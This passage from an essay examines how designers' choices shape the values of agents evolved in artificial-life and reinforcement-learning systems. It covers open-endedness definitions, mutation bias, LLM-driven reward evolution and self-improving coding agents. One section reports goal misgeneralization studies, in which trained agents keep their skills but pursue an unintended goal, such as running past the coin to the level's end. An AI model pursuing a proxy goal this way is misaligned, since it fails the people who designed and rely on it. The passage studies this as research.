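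A researcher can type a description, such as "a caterpillar", and ASAL searches for rules that produce something CLIP considers a good match. It can also search without a description for worlds that keep changing. For this, it compares the picture of a world at each time T with the most similar earlier picture and takes the average:

score = average over T of [max over T′ < T of similarity(picture at T, picture at T′)]

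A low score means that the world keeps producing pictures unlike any it has produced before. Kumar and colleagues calculated the score for all 262,144 sets of rules in a family of grid worlds. Conway's Game of Life, which is famous for its complex patterns, belongs to this family and ranked among the most open-ended 5 percent.

Like the formula for novelty search, this one contains no goal and depends entirely on a measure of similarity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this measure must reflect someone's point of view. They say the function that turns pictures into numbers "embodies the observer", and they use CLIP as a substitute for a human observer. For example, almost every pixel on a screen of static changes from one moment to the next, so a program that compared pixels would detect constant novelty, while a person would see the same grey fuzz.

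They also tested how much the choice of observer matters, by using different observers to search for varied patterns in Lenia and varied flocks of simulated birds. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2, a model that learned from images without captions, at finding patterns that look different to people. Both were clearly better than comparing pixels. The results therefore depended less on which of the two models was used than on using a model trained on a large collection of images instead of raw pixels. The evidence is informal, since the researchers compared the results by eye.

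Lenia's patterns do not value anything, so ASAL has not yet determined any agent's values. But the rules of a world affect which values can evolve there, as the experiments on sharing and stealing showed. If a researcher used ASAL to choose a world for evolving agents, a preference for worlds that look lively to people would already have influenced which values could evolve by the time the first agent appeared.

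Automating the next step would not remove this preference. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second model, Gemma-3, proposes what to search for next. The researcher no longer has to write each description, but the model that writes it learned from human data.

### Open-ended to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the observer part of the definition of open-endedness. A system produces a series of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to trained agents. An observer watches and tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

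- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineer has seen ten aircraft designs from a program and tries to predict later ones. Her expected error is 3 for design 20 and 5 for design 30, so the later design is harder for her to predict. After she sees five more designs, her expected error for design 20 drops to 2, so she is learning from what she sees. If both patterns continued forever, the program would be open-ended for her. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which could never learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knew everything about aircraft.

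The definition also excludes television static. A viewer can learn the overall pattern of the noise, but after that sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching to a channel with a randomly chosen kind of noise, there is always something new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues leave the definition of what is interesting to the observer, whose choice of ℓ determines which errors count. An engineer who cares about the shape of the wings and a painter who cares about the colour of the fuselage could watch the same program and disagree about whether it was open-ended. Hughes and colleagues regard humans as the "pre-eminent" observers for AI research, because the point is to make things that are valuable to people. They say AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than any human, is open-ended for human players largely because humans invented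 the game.

The designer's choice of what can vary also limits how long a system stays open-ended. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET will run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. AdA, a system from Google DeepMind with 25 billion possible tasks, began to level off after about a month of training.

Under the definition, the observer may not intervene, so it does not influence the agents. Natural evolution, for example, can be open-ended for a biologist whose interest in giraffes had no effect on how giraffes evolved. An observer's standards begin to shape agents when they are used to select which tasks, agents or worlds continue. Hughes and colleagues suggest doing this by putting a "proxy observer" inside the system to steer it towards what people would find novel and interesting, and they cite OMNI as early evidence that this works. The proxy observer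 then partly determines what is selected, so the choice of observer can be a value choice.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose a definition without an observer. They object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without ever getting better at anything. In their view, a world is open-ended if an agent has to keep acquiring useful information in order to keep improving. They measure this with the bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ:

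B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which E[reward from A] ≥ ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the world, A for the agent's action, and I(θ; A) for how much information about θ goes into choosing A. The bit-equivalent of ρ is therefore the least information about θ an agent needs to earn ρ on average. A world is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

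Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended world is in effect an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, changes the reward by a fixed amount, and these amounts follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. About 16 percent of the switches therefore increase the reward, and the rest reduce it. An agent can always earn more by finding another good switch, but it needs new information each time. By contrast, a machine with eight buttons is not open-ended, however large its rewards, because specifying the best button never takes more than three bits.

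This definition replaces the observer with a reward. If the designer made the reward depend on only the first three switches, only eight settings would matter, and the same endless row would no longer be open-ended. An evolved reward could be used instead, which would make open-endedness relative to the agent's own standard, but that standard would still depend on the world in which it evolved. Both definitions require deciding which errors or rewards count before calling a system open-ended.

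### How training levels change what an agent pursues

People's standards might shape a curriculum without shaping the agent's values, if the curriculum teaches skills and the reward determines what the agent will want. POET's walkers, for example, all learned to go forward, whichever courses they trained on.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic evidence against this view. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The agents kept their skills but appeared to pursue a different goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

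When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, even though the reward and the rules of the game had not changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with less variety in the coin's position. Agents that had seen the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level later found it wherever it was placed.

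Two other games show different ways for this to happen:

- **Keys and chests.** Agents earned a reward for opening chests, which takes a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, they tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests. Scarcity had made a means look like an end.
- **Lines and gems.** Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89 percent of the time. In training, colour and shape had always gone together, so nothing in the reward favoured one over the other.

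We should be careful about calling these goals values. An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up quite often, because it lies in the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent did not prefer the end of the level to the coin, because it had never learned to detect the coin. The training levels would then have influenced which things the agent could have preferences about, which is more basic than the preferences themselves.

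Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different goals. The part that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated how good a situation was had learned to favour a particular kind of place, so an observer would infer different values from each.

### Regret and the designer's goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare levels matter so much and what a self-generated curriculum can do about them. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze.

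Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, and the cheese is in the corner in all but ten of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average score of 0.99 out of 1. Training that accepts any score within 0.01 of the best possible may therefore produce such a mouse, which would score zero if the cheese were later never in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof shows only that training can produce such an agent, not that it will. But it does not depend on how the training works, so it would also apply to an evolutionary run that kept any agent with a nearly perfect score.

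An adversary that looks for high regret can fill the curriculum with the ten unusual levels, where the best mouse scores 1 and the corner-seeker scores 0. The corner-seeker's regret is then 1 instead of 0.01, which is too large to be overlooked in training. The second theorem covers an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Such an agent will score within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

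In experiments, agents trained on random samples of levels reliably went for the cheese only once it was away from the corner in about 10 percent of them. With regret-based curricula, 1 percent was enough. The most advanced version worked at every nonzero share the team tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it was given the best possible score on each level. When the same method had to estimate that score in a game with keys and chests, it did worse than random sampling.

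This version of the adversary makes new levels by editing old ones, and the editing rule can determine whether the mouse ends up seeking cheese or corners, even if the designer thinks of it as a way to add variety. In the main experiments, the adversary's edits could never move the cheese out of the corner, so it could make more levels with cheese elsewhere only after it had come across one. With a different editing rule, it could prevent corner-seeking even if all the original levels had the cheese in the corner.

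These results too show some counterfactual independence. With random sampling, the mouse went for the cheese whether the cheese was away from the corner in a tenth of the levels or in all of them, so a designer who chose any share in that range would have got much the same goal.

The regret method depends on a reliable reward for the true goal in the unusual levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. The adversary chooses levels only by their regret, which is calculated from the designer's reward for cheese. If the designer had rewarded the corner instead, the same adversary would have chosen levels that exposed cheese-seekers. Here, the agent followed the designer's reward more closely when the system chose its own levels than when the levels were random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the effect to grow, because more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries.

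## Starting material, mutation and inherited human data

Selection, whether by a written score or by survival alone, can only act on agents that already exist. Variation produces those agents by altering earlier ones, so the designer's starting material and variation operator also affect which values can evolve. Mutation acts on an agent's code, and even when it is random and every change to the code is equally likely, it can produce some kinds of agent much more often than others.

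### Why some forms appear more often than others

Biologists call the inherited code a genotype and the form it produces a phenotype. Many genotypes usually produce the same phenotype. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, define the frequency of a phenotype p as

F(p) = N(p) / N

where N is the number of possible genotypes and N(p) is the number that produce p. In the systems they discuss, a small minority of phenotypes accounts for most of the genotypes. Mutation tends to produce a phenotype in proportion to its frequency, so a phenotype that is a thousand times rarer takes roughly a thousand times longer to appear.

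Schaper and Louis's main example is RNA, a chain molecule built from four chemical letters, whose order determines the shape it folds into. They simulated a population that began with one common shape and measured how long it took to discover others. They estimate that the discovery times differ by ten orders of magnitude. If the quickest discovery took an hour, the slowest would take more than a million years.

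Schaper and Louis then made two new shapes fitter than the original, with the rarer one the fitter of the two. Because the more frequent shape appeared earlier and more often, it was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one was far fitter. They call this the "arrival of the frequent". A higher mutation rate made the rarer shape more likely to appear at least once, so a designer can influence the outcome through the mutation rate and the length of the run.

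The starting genotype also affects what evolves. Single mutations from the original RNA shape could produce only some of the other shapes, and they could not produce a few that were common overall. A population that started from a different shape would have had different shapes one mutation away. In Tierra, Ray's first program similarly made it easy for parasites to evolve.

### When every form is equally fit

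*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which common forms win without any hidden advantage. In the model, square tiles stick together into flat shapes. The genotype is a string of 384 ones and zeros that describes up to 16 kinds of tile and which sides stick to each other. Selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit.

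Only 17 of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn. If every shape had been equally likely to evolve, these 17 would have made up about one in 770,000 of the outcomes, but they made up about 30 percent. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but it can't explain why so many were symmetrical.

Johnston and colleagues also ran versions in which every shape that assembled reliably had the same fitness, whatever its size, and versions in which each shape's fitness was random. The bias toward simple shapes remained. They could predict how often a shape would evolve by generating genotypes at random and counting how often that shape appeared. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that random sampling, which leaves out selection, also predicts very well how often RNA shapes occur in nature.

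The explanation is that simple forms need fewer instructions. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. The chance that it types a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times will produce 1,000 digits, and the chance of typing that program is 1 in M²¹. A symmetrical shape also repeats its parts, so it needs only a short set of instructions, and the rest of the genotype can vary without changing it. Johnston and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the probability P(p) that a random genotype produces p:

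P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) is roughly the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants that depend on how genotypes produce phenotypes. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit.

This could affect a value. Suppose the red and blue foods in the meadow are now equally nourishing, so selection favors neither taste. Three binary digits code an agent's taste. The combination 111 makes it like blue, the other seven make it like red, and each mutation flips one digit at random. Over time, a lineage will spend seven eighths of its generations liking red. If the designer instead lets the first digit alone determine taste, the lineage will spend half its generations liking red. The meadow and the selection criterion are the same in both cases, so how the designer codes taste is a value choice.

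The coding can also rule out a form completely. In the 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that draws stick figures called biomorphs from nine whole numbers, and he bred them by picking the ones he liked. The drawing rule pairs every line that leans left with one that leans right, so no amount of selection could produce a lopsided biomorph. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) examined about 46 million biomorph genotypes and found the same bias toward simple forms. Simple biomorphs appeared more often in simulations without selection, and in simulations with selection, a common biomorph could beat a fitter but rarer one. Dawkins himself had trouble retracing the path to a figure that looked like an insect.

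All this evidence concerns shapes, so its relevance to values is less certain. Johnston and colleagues point out that neural networks with random settings also tend to produce simple outputs. If that holds for the networks that evaluate outcomes, a rule like "more food is better" may arise more easily than one with many exceptions. These studies did not test that possibility, and Johnston and colleagues expect the bias toward simplicity to be weak for complex traits that many genes influence.

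The general preference for simplicity may be largely independent of the designer, since it appeared in several systems and at a range of mutation rates. But the designer's coding still helps determine which forms count as simple.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random mutation works poorly on ordinary computer programs because most random changes break them. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to write the changes. The model was trained on a great deal of human code and text, so the changed programs usually run and the changes often make sense. Designers use the model as a variation operator because it is strongly biased toward such changes.

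Habitats, the Google DeepMind system with evolving rewards, works this way. To decide which pairs of reward and policy survive, it tests every policy on every reward in the population. Suppose there are three pairs in the card world, with these scores:

| | Reward for sorting | Reward for matching | Reward for hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to sort | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy trained to match | 9 | 10 | 1 |
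| Policy trained to hoard | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Random moves | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Only the matching pair survives. The hoarding pair dies out because its policy, though better at hoarding than the other two, does worse than random moves. The sorting pair dies out because the policy trained to match is better at sorting than the policy trained to sort. In one real run, a policy trained on a complicated arithmetic reward displaced four specialists in this way, and the population had fewer kinds of behaviour until new rewards appeared.

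A language model then creates new rewards in two roles. As the Planner, it receives the reward programs, the table of scores, and two figures summarising how good the policies are at their own rewards and how much they differ from each other. It sets the number of new rewards to make. For each one, it writes a short instruction and selects up to three surviving parents, or none to start afresh. As the Mutator, it turns each instruction into a program, with up to four attempts to write one that runs.

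Bolouri and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the policies' rows in the table, after rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1. For policies i and j with rows fᵢ and fⱼ, the difference is

1 − (fᵢ · fⱼ) / (|fᵢ| × |fⱼ|)

Two policies with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a difference of 1, while two with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a difference of 0.2. The population's diversity is the average difference over all pairs of policies.

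They compared Habitats with two simpler methods. In direct mutation, the Mutator varies the surviving rewards without a Planner. In independent generation, the Mutator writes new rewards without being given any parents. The table shows the diversity of the final populations, averaged over three runs.

| World | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card table | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
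| Cart balancing a pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats ended with about 1.8 times the diversity of direct mutation and 2.5 times that of independent generation. All three methods used the same survival rule and gave each policy the same amount of training. They differed only in how they made new rewards and how many, so the gap came from variation rather than the survival rule.

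Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Each method scores its policies with its own rewards, so the three diversity figures are not on a common scale. A second test avoids this problem. For each method, the researchers took 15 policies from the final population and trained a new agent to switch between them on ten card tasks chosen in advance. After 10,000 practice games, the agent using the Habitats policies won 62 percent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 games, with ties counted as half a win. The agents using policies from direct mutation and independent generation won 53 and 47 percent, respectively.

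### What stayed fixed in Habitats

The rewards could change a great deal, but the designers kept much else the same throughout a run:

- **The world.** The cards have numbers from 1 to 8 and no suits, so no reward can favour hearts over spades.
- **The interface.** A reward program scores one move at a time and can remember earlier moves only until the game ends. No reward can therefore favour something that takes several games to achieve.
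- **The survival rule and training time.** These favour rewards that a policy can learn quickly.
- **The prompts.** The Mutator's instructions ask for "interesting and diverse behaviors" and for reward functions that are as simple as possible.
- **The language model.** The same model acted as Planner and Mutator for the whole run.

The prompts shape the results more than the phrase "open-ended evolution" suggests. The Planner's instructions state that a diversity below 0.3 risks stagnation, and they call for radical mutations when diversity is low and the policies score well on their own rewards. The designers therefore asked for the variety they later measured. This is a value choice, although it appears in the instructions for variation and not in the survival rule.

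Bolouri and colleagues' clearest example of an evolved behaviour is a cheetah that gallops backwards. The prompt for the cheetah world lists "running backward" among its examples of interesting objectives, although they write that such behaviours arose without a target behaviour. The prompt for the hopper includes "hopping as high as possible" as a suggestion, and one of the evolved hoppers does that. The content of these objectives is not independent of the designers.

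Other evolved objectives have no such obvious source in the prompts. In the cart world, the designers' examples include balancing the pole upright and swinging it, but one evolved reward favours a cart that travels at a steady speed with the pole hanging straight down. A language model, not the designers, wrote this objective, so like the kitchen tasks that GPT-4 proposed, it still lacks content independence.

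The choice of model also affected the results. In the card world, Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats for 30 generations with each of three Gemini models and kept everything else the same. The final diversity of objectives was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. Nearly all the policies mastered their own rewards in every case. The test did not compare the content of the objectives, but it shows that a designer can change what evolves by replacing the model that proposes mutations.

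### Can more freedom strengthen the starting values?

The designer might reduce this influence by letting agents change more of the system. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* gives some evidence on whether this works. Its agents, which run on Claude Opus 5, each improve a program over 15 sessions. An agent makes one main change per session, and only the code and notes it saves carry over to the next. Later sessions therefore inherit the results of earlier ones, but this is not evolution in the usual sense because each run has a single lineage and no rivals.

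Every agent reads an instruction file at the start of each session. Four versions of the file each contain a short statement based on a type of human value described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The openness statement favours bold changes, and the conservation statement favours small, well-tested ones. The self-enhancement statement is about beating records, and the self-transcendence statement is about being useful to everyone. In a fifth version, the statement is only that the agent has no inherent values, and a sixth contains irrelevant remarks about birdsong and evening light. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks.

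On the 2048 task, these were the average final scores when agents could edit the whole program:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 132,455 |
| No values | 126,177 |
| Openness | 120,805 |
| Conservation | 113,244 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 103,561 |
| Self-transcendence | 78,627 |

The researchers measure the spread by subtracting the lowest average from the highest and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of all the final scores. The spread is 1.81 for the editable program and 0.70 for the fixed engine, whose settings the agents could still adjust. The researchers suggest that the freedom to choose or replace algorithms may give values more influence.

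The two figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Without the self-transcendence group, the larger gap between the highest and lowest averages would fall by nearly half, from 53,828 points to 28,894, or about 0.97 of the same standard deviation. The irrelevant remarks also lowered scores significantly compared with the no-values version, so the content of the values can't explain every difference.

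Even if the statements had no effect, chance alone would give six groups of ten runs a spread of about 0.8 on average. The spread of 0.70 with the fixed engine is therefore no evidence that the statements had an effect there, but the spread of 1.81 is well above what chance would usually produce.

The two versions differed in their engines as well as in freedom. The fixed engine was already highly optimised, and scores hardly changed over the sessions, so the agents had little room to do better or worse than each other. A cleaner test would give both groups the same good engine and let only one group rewrite it.

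A different task shows more clearly how a starting value can shape what agents build. The program has to draw a boundary that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten agents with the openness statement ended with programs that could search through freely shaped areas, while all ten with the conservation statement kept to areas made of adjoining columns. The task, model and scoring were the same for both groups, but the first group's programs averaged 1,771 lines and the second group's averaged 395.

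An example shows how freedom could have this effect. Suppose a bold agent has a 20 percent chance of replacing its main algorithm in each session, and a cautious agent has a 2 percent chance. After 15 sessions, about 96 percent of bold agents and 26 percent of cautious ones will have replaced it at least once. If the designer forbids replacement, neither kind will replace it, so this difference in their dispositions won't affect the program.

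But these agents could change only their code, not their values, because the system restored the original value statement before every session. In a follow-up on the fishing task, the researchers let agents revise their statements. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores fell from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The openness group still scored highest and the conservation group lowest, but both had moved towards the middle.

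The answer therefore seems to depend on what the agents can change. If their starting values are fixed, letting them rewrite their code can give those values more influence. But the values can weaken if the agents can rewrite them, and selection may weaken them further. Selection and Bailey's inheritance rule weakened the Ents' initial liking for coins, but no comparable pressure acted on the coding agents' statements in the main experiments.

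### The designer and the human record

A language model also brings in ideas that the designer of a run never thought of. Let d stand for the designer's decisions and h for the human writing that the model learned from. The probability that a run ends in values v is then P(v | d, h). The designer's influence is how much this probability changes when d changes and h stays the same, and the influence of human writing is defined the same way, with h changing and d fixed. A designer who chooses a model trained on certain writing affects the outcome, but the ideas in that writing came from other people.

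The card world contains an example of the second kind of influence. Several of its evolved rewards involve prime numbers, including *Prime Sandwich*, *Prime Sum* and *Ascending Prime Straight*. Nothing in the rules of the world makes 2, 3, 5 and 7 special, and the prompt's examples do not mention primes. A variation operator that picked at random from the 256 possible sets of the eight card values would choose exactly the primes once in 256 attempts on average. The language model used primes repeatedly, most likely because people have written so much about them. Selection then kept some of these rewards because policies could learn them.

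The coding agents also had habits that did not come from any value statement. On the fishing task, agents with no stated values wrote programs averaging 949 lines, between the averages for the openness and conservation groups. In another follow-up, a research agent read papers about AI and condensed them into two new value statements. Both were often cautious and resembled the conservation statement. The researchers suggest that combining many papers may favour the safest and most common ideas. If so, a tendency towards caution can come from human writing without any one person choosing it.

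The designers' choices and inherited human data can be hard to separate, even in a single sentence of a prompt. A language model trained on human text drafted the four main value statements from the work of the psychologist Schwartz. The researchers edited the statements and decided to use them, but the content came from Schwartz's theory through the model.

The effect of a designer's words also depends on the model that receives them. On the fishing task, the openness group outscored the conservation group by about 60,000 points with Claude Opus and about 86,000 with the cheaper Claude Sonnet. With Claude Haiku, the cheapest of the three, the two groups scored about the same. A designer who used only Haiku might have concluded that the choice between these two statements made no difference.

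Comparisons between models do not isolate the influence of human writing, however, because models also differ in size and in how their developers selected the data and trained the model afterwards. Those developers may have no part in designing the evolutionary run, but their decisions affect it. To isolate the data's influence, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different collections of text and use each in the same run. Neither Habitats nor the study of coding agents did this.

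The distinction matters for the claim that evolved values are free of their designer. Suppose ten laboratories write different prompts for the same language model, and all end up with agents that like prime numbers. That preference would be counterfactually independent of the laboratories' prompts, but it would still depend on what people had written. If the aim is the non-human point of view that Gudmunsen hopes for, replacing one designer's influence with that of millions of human writers would not help much.

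## Random worlds, chosen runs and how to measure the designer's share

A designer who wants less influence over the agents could write a general program that fills in the details of their world. Gudmunsen suggests doing this for both the environment and the first organisms.

Gudmunsen thinks the designer could still undermine the agents' autonomy. If the procedure generates 10,000 environments and 10,000 agents, and the designer then picks the ones most likely to develop brains, the designer again controls the outcome. Gudmunsen proposes picking at random instead.

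Gudmunsen does not apply this rule consistently. The ability to reason with concepts seems to have evolved only once on Earth, so a random world might never produce it. Gudmunsen therefore allows a designer to create or select environments with the kinds of changes that may have led chimp-like animals to evolve into humans. Gudmunsen accepts that this increases the designer's causal contribution, but doubts that it does so enough to undermine autonomy. If choosing a world for its chance of producing concepts does not threaten autonomy, it is hard to see why choosing one for its chance of producing brains would.

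### A lottery needs odds

Even a designer who always picked at random would have to decide how likely each world should be. Suppose every world is a square with sides between 10 and 100 metres. If the program makes every side length equally likely, half the worlds will have a side below 55 metres. But the program could instead make every area between 100 and 10,000 square metres equally likely. A side of 55 metres gives an area of 3,025 square metres, so the share of worlds below that size is

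(3,025 − 100) / (10,000 − 100) ≈ 0.30

Both programs choose at random from the same possible worlds. Neither is more neutral than the other, because a choice that is uniform over side lengths is not uniform over areas, and vice versa.

The difference can affect values. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulations, the size of the world influenced whether agents learned to forage far from water. Suppose that agents evolve a liking for sharing only in worlds with a side of at least 55 metres. About 50 percent of the worlds from the first program will produce sharers, compared with about 70 percent from the second. In general, if d is the design of the lottery and w is a world,

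P(v | d) = sum over all w of P(w | d) × P(v | w)

The designer no longer picks w, but still sets P(w | d), the probability of each world.

Choosing between the two programs at random does not remove the designer's influence. If the designer flips a coin to decide, about 40 percent of worlds will have a side below 55 metres. This is a third set of odds, which the designer set by choosing the coin and the two programs.

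The lottery does make it harder for a designer to pick a world that suits a particular aim. A designer could also run both programs and look for values that evolve equally often under each. Those values would not depend on which of the two programs the designer chose, but the evidence for this would come from comparing the two lotteries, not from the randomness of either one.

### Choosing among runs

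Many random worlds would probably soon contain nothing alive. In one of Spronck and Berendsen's settings, only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. A designer who keeps generating random worlds until one supports life has added a selection criterion, though a fairly mild one.

Researchers also decide which runs to stop, and this can favour some values over others. Suppose that 100 runs are under way. If left alone, 80 would produce agents that like to stay where they are, and 20 would produce agents that like to explore. After a week, a researcher stops the runs that look dull, which include three quarters of the first kind and one quarter of the second. That leaves 20 runs with agents that stay put and 15 with explorers. The share of explorers has risen from 20 to 43 percent, although the researcher has not changed a single agent or world:

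P(explorers | kept) = (0.75 × 0.20) / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

Stopping one run changes which agents exist at the end, and therefore which values people find, but it does not change what the agents in another run value.

Publication has a less direct effect. A paper about the most exciting run cannot alter the agents in it, but it can mislead readers about what usually evolves and influence the next design. Measurements can also influence later designs. Taylor and colleagues report that Simon Hickinbotham developed a measure of evolutionary activity and used it to guide improvements to Tierra and another system, Stringmol. Hickinbotham also suggested that, with enough good measures, researchers could build a "meta-evolver" for open-ended evolution. If such a program selected worlds by their scores, the people who wrote the measures would influence which worlds survived.

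Which runs researchers keep may also depend on what people can understand. Alastair Channon told the same workshop that his system, Geb, counted as open-ended under a standard set of statistics, but that the behaviour evolving in it became harder and harder to observe. A researcher who kept only the runs that people could understand might discard a world like Geb.

This problem becomes more serious when people want to use evolved agents. Gudmunsen imagines a designer who finds the parts of an organism that respond to moral reasons, extracts them as a "moral module", and builds a translator so that the module can judge real situations. Gudmunsen warns that the translator could introduce bias. Bias could also enter earlier, because the designer must first recognise some part of the organism as moral and could easily overlook a morality very unlike our own. Gudmunsen also expects simpler minds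 with separate parts to be easier to take apart. Selecting agents for use would therefore tend to favour familiar values in simple minds, even though the project was meant to find a non-human point of view.

### An anthropologist among the designers

Designers may also make choices without noticing them. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, and he described them and the worlds they built in *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). According to Masoud Yazdani's review, *Scientists who need to get ALife* (Times Higher Education, 1999), Helmreich argues that the scientists' ideas about gender, family, race, economics and the cosmos shape these worlds.

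One of Helmreich's examples is the word "seed", which Tom Ray used for the self-copying program that starts a run of Tierra. Helmreich connects the word with a Judeo-Christian image of reproduction in which an active male seed enters passive, nurturing soil. Ray strongly disagreed in a reply printed in the book, objecting that Helmreich had never learned what "seed" meant to Ray and complaining that the researchers "could be replaced by anyone" without changing Helmreich's thesis.

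The computer scientist Susan Stepney was also unconvinced in a 2001 review of *Silicon Second Nature*. She accepts that culture affects scientists but finds some of Helmreich's charges contradictory. Helmreich sees a heterosexual bias in programs that combine code from two parents. But in Echo, a system by John Holland whose organisms have no sex, Helmreich sees a masculine individual presented as universal. Stepney objects that, on this reading, a designer faces the charge of bias whether the program includes sex or leaves it out.

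We can test some of these readings by asking what the code requires and what would happen if someone changed it:

- **The word "seed".** If Ray had called the first program a "starter", Tierra would have run in exactly the same way. The word may reveal something about the culture of the field, but it isn't a value choice in Tierra.
- **A single ancestor.** Tierra needs at least one program that can copy itself, or nothing will reproduce. It does not need to start with only one, and it does not need the one that Ray wrote, which made parasites easy to evolve. The choice of ancestor therefore affects the results.
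- **The number of parents.** Programs can reproduce alone or by combining code from two parents, and the second method does not require two sexes. But the number of parents affects relatedness, and so whether altruism can spread.

Helmreich's reading is therefore more convincing about the structure of these worlds than about their vocabulary. Stepney's objection is a good reason not to infer a designer's psychology from the code, since critics can make the same accusation against opposite designs, but it does not show that the designs are neutral.

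Names might matter more in newer systems that use a language model to write mutations. The model may respond differently to a prompt with the name "Adam" for the first organism than to one with "organism 1". Researchers could test this by changing the name and repeating the run.

Stepney would have preferred a book about how researchers' biases affect what they study, what they assume in their models and how they interpret results, and also wanted to know how the field might benefit from including different biases. One way to find out would be to give several teams the same task and compare what evolves in their worlds.

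### Replaying evolution

Biologists already have a method for comparisons of this kind. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" to see whether evolution would produce the same living things again. In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues did something similar with bacteria. They took 12 populations that had evolved separately for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose, started three new populations from each, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. They then divided the results into three parts:

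- **Adaptation** is the average change across all the populations.
- **Chance** is the variation among populations with the same ancestor.
- **History** is the additional variation among populations with different ancestors.

Adaptation to maltose largely erased the fitness differences that had built up on glucose. Travisano and colleagues suspected that a much longer history might be harder to erase.

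Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, applied the method to self-copying programs. They found that history mattered more when the old and new environments were similar, and adaptation when they differed. Populations soon lost the ability to do computations that were no longer rewarded, but populations that had developed few computational abilities in their first environment could not acquire them in the second.

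Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) tested the effect of a longer history in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*. They started ten populations from the same program in Avida and rewarded them for performing any of 38 logical operations. They copied the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 units of time. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 units of time. One environment rewarded the original 38 operations and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

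In the environment that kept the old rewards, adaptation contributed several times as much as history to the fitness of populations with the shortest history, but history contributed at least as much as adaptation in those with the longest. In the environment that rewarded only new operations, adaptation contributed more than even the longest history within a few thousand units of time. Selection on program length was weak, so history and chance explained most of the variation in length in both environments.

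This suggests that the effects of a designer's early choice can last a long time if later worlds reward the same things, or if selection has little effect on the trait in question. They can fade quickly if a new world rewards something else, but the designer still has influence. In Avida, the experimenter decides which operations earn a reward, so what Bundy and colleagues call adaptation is a response to another design choice.

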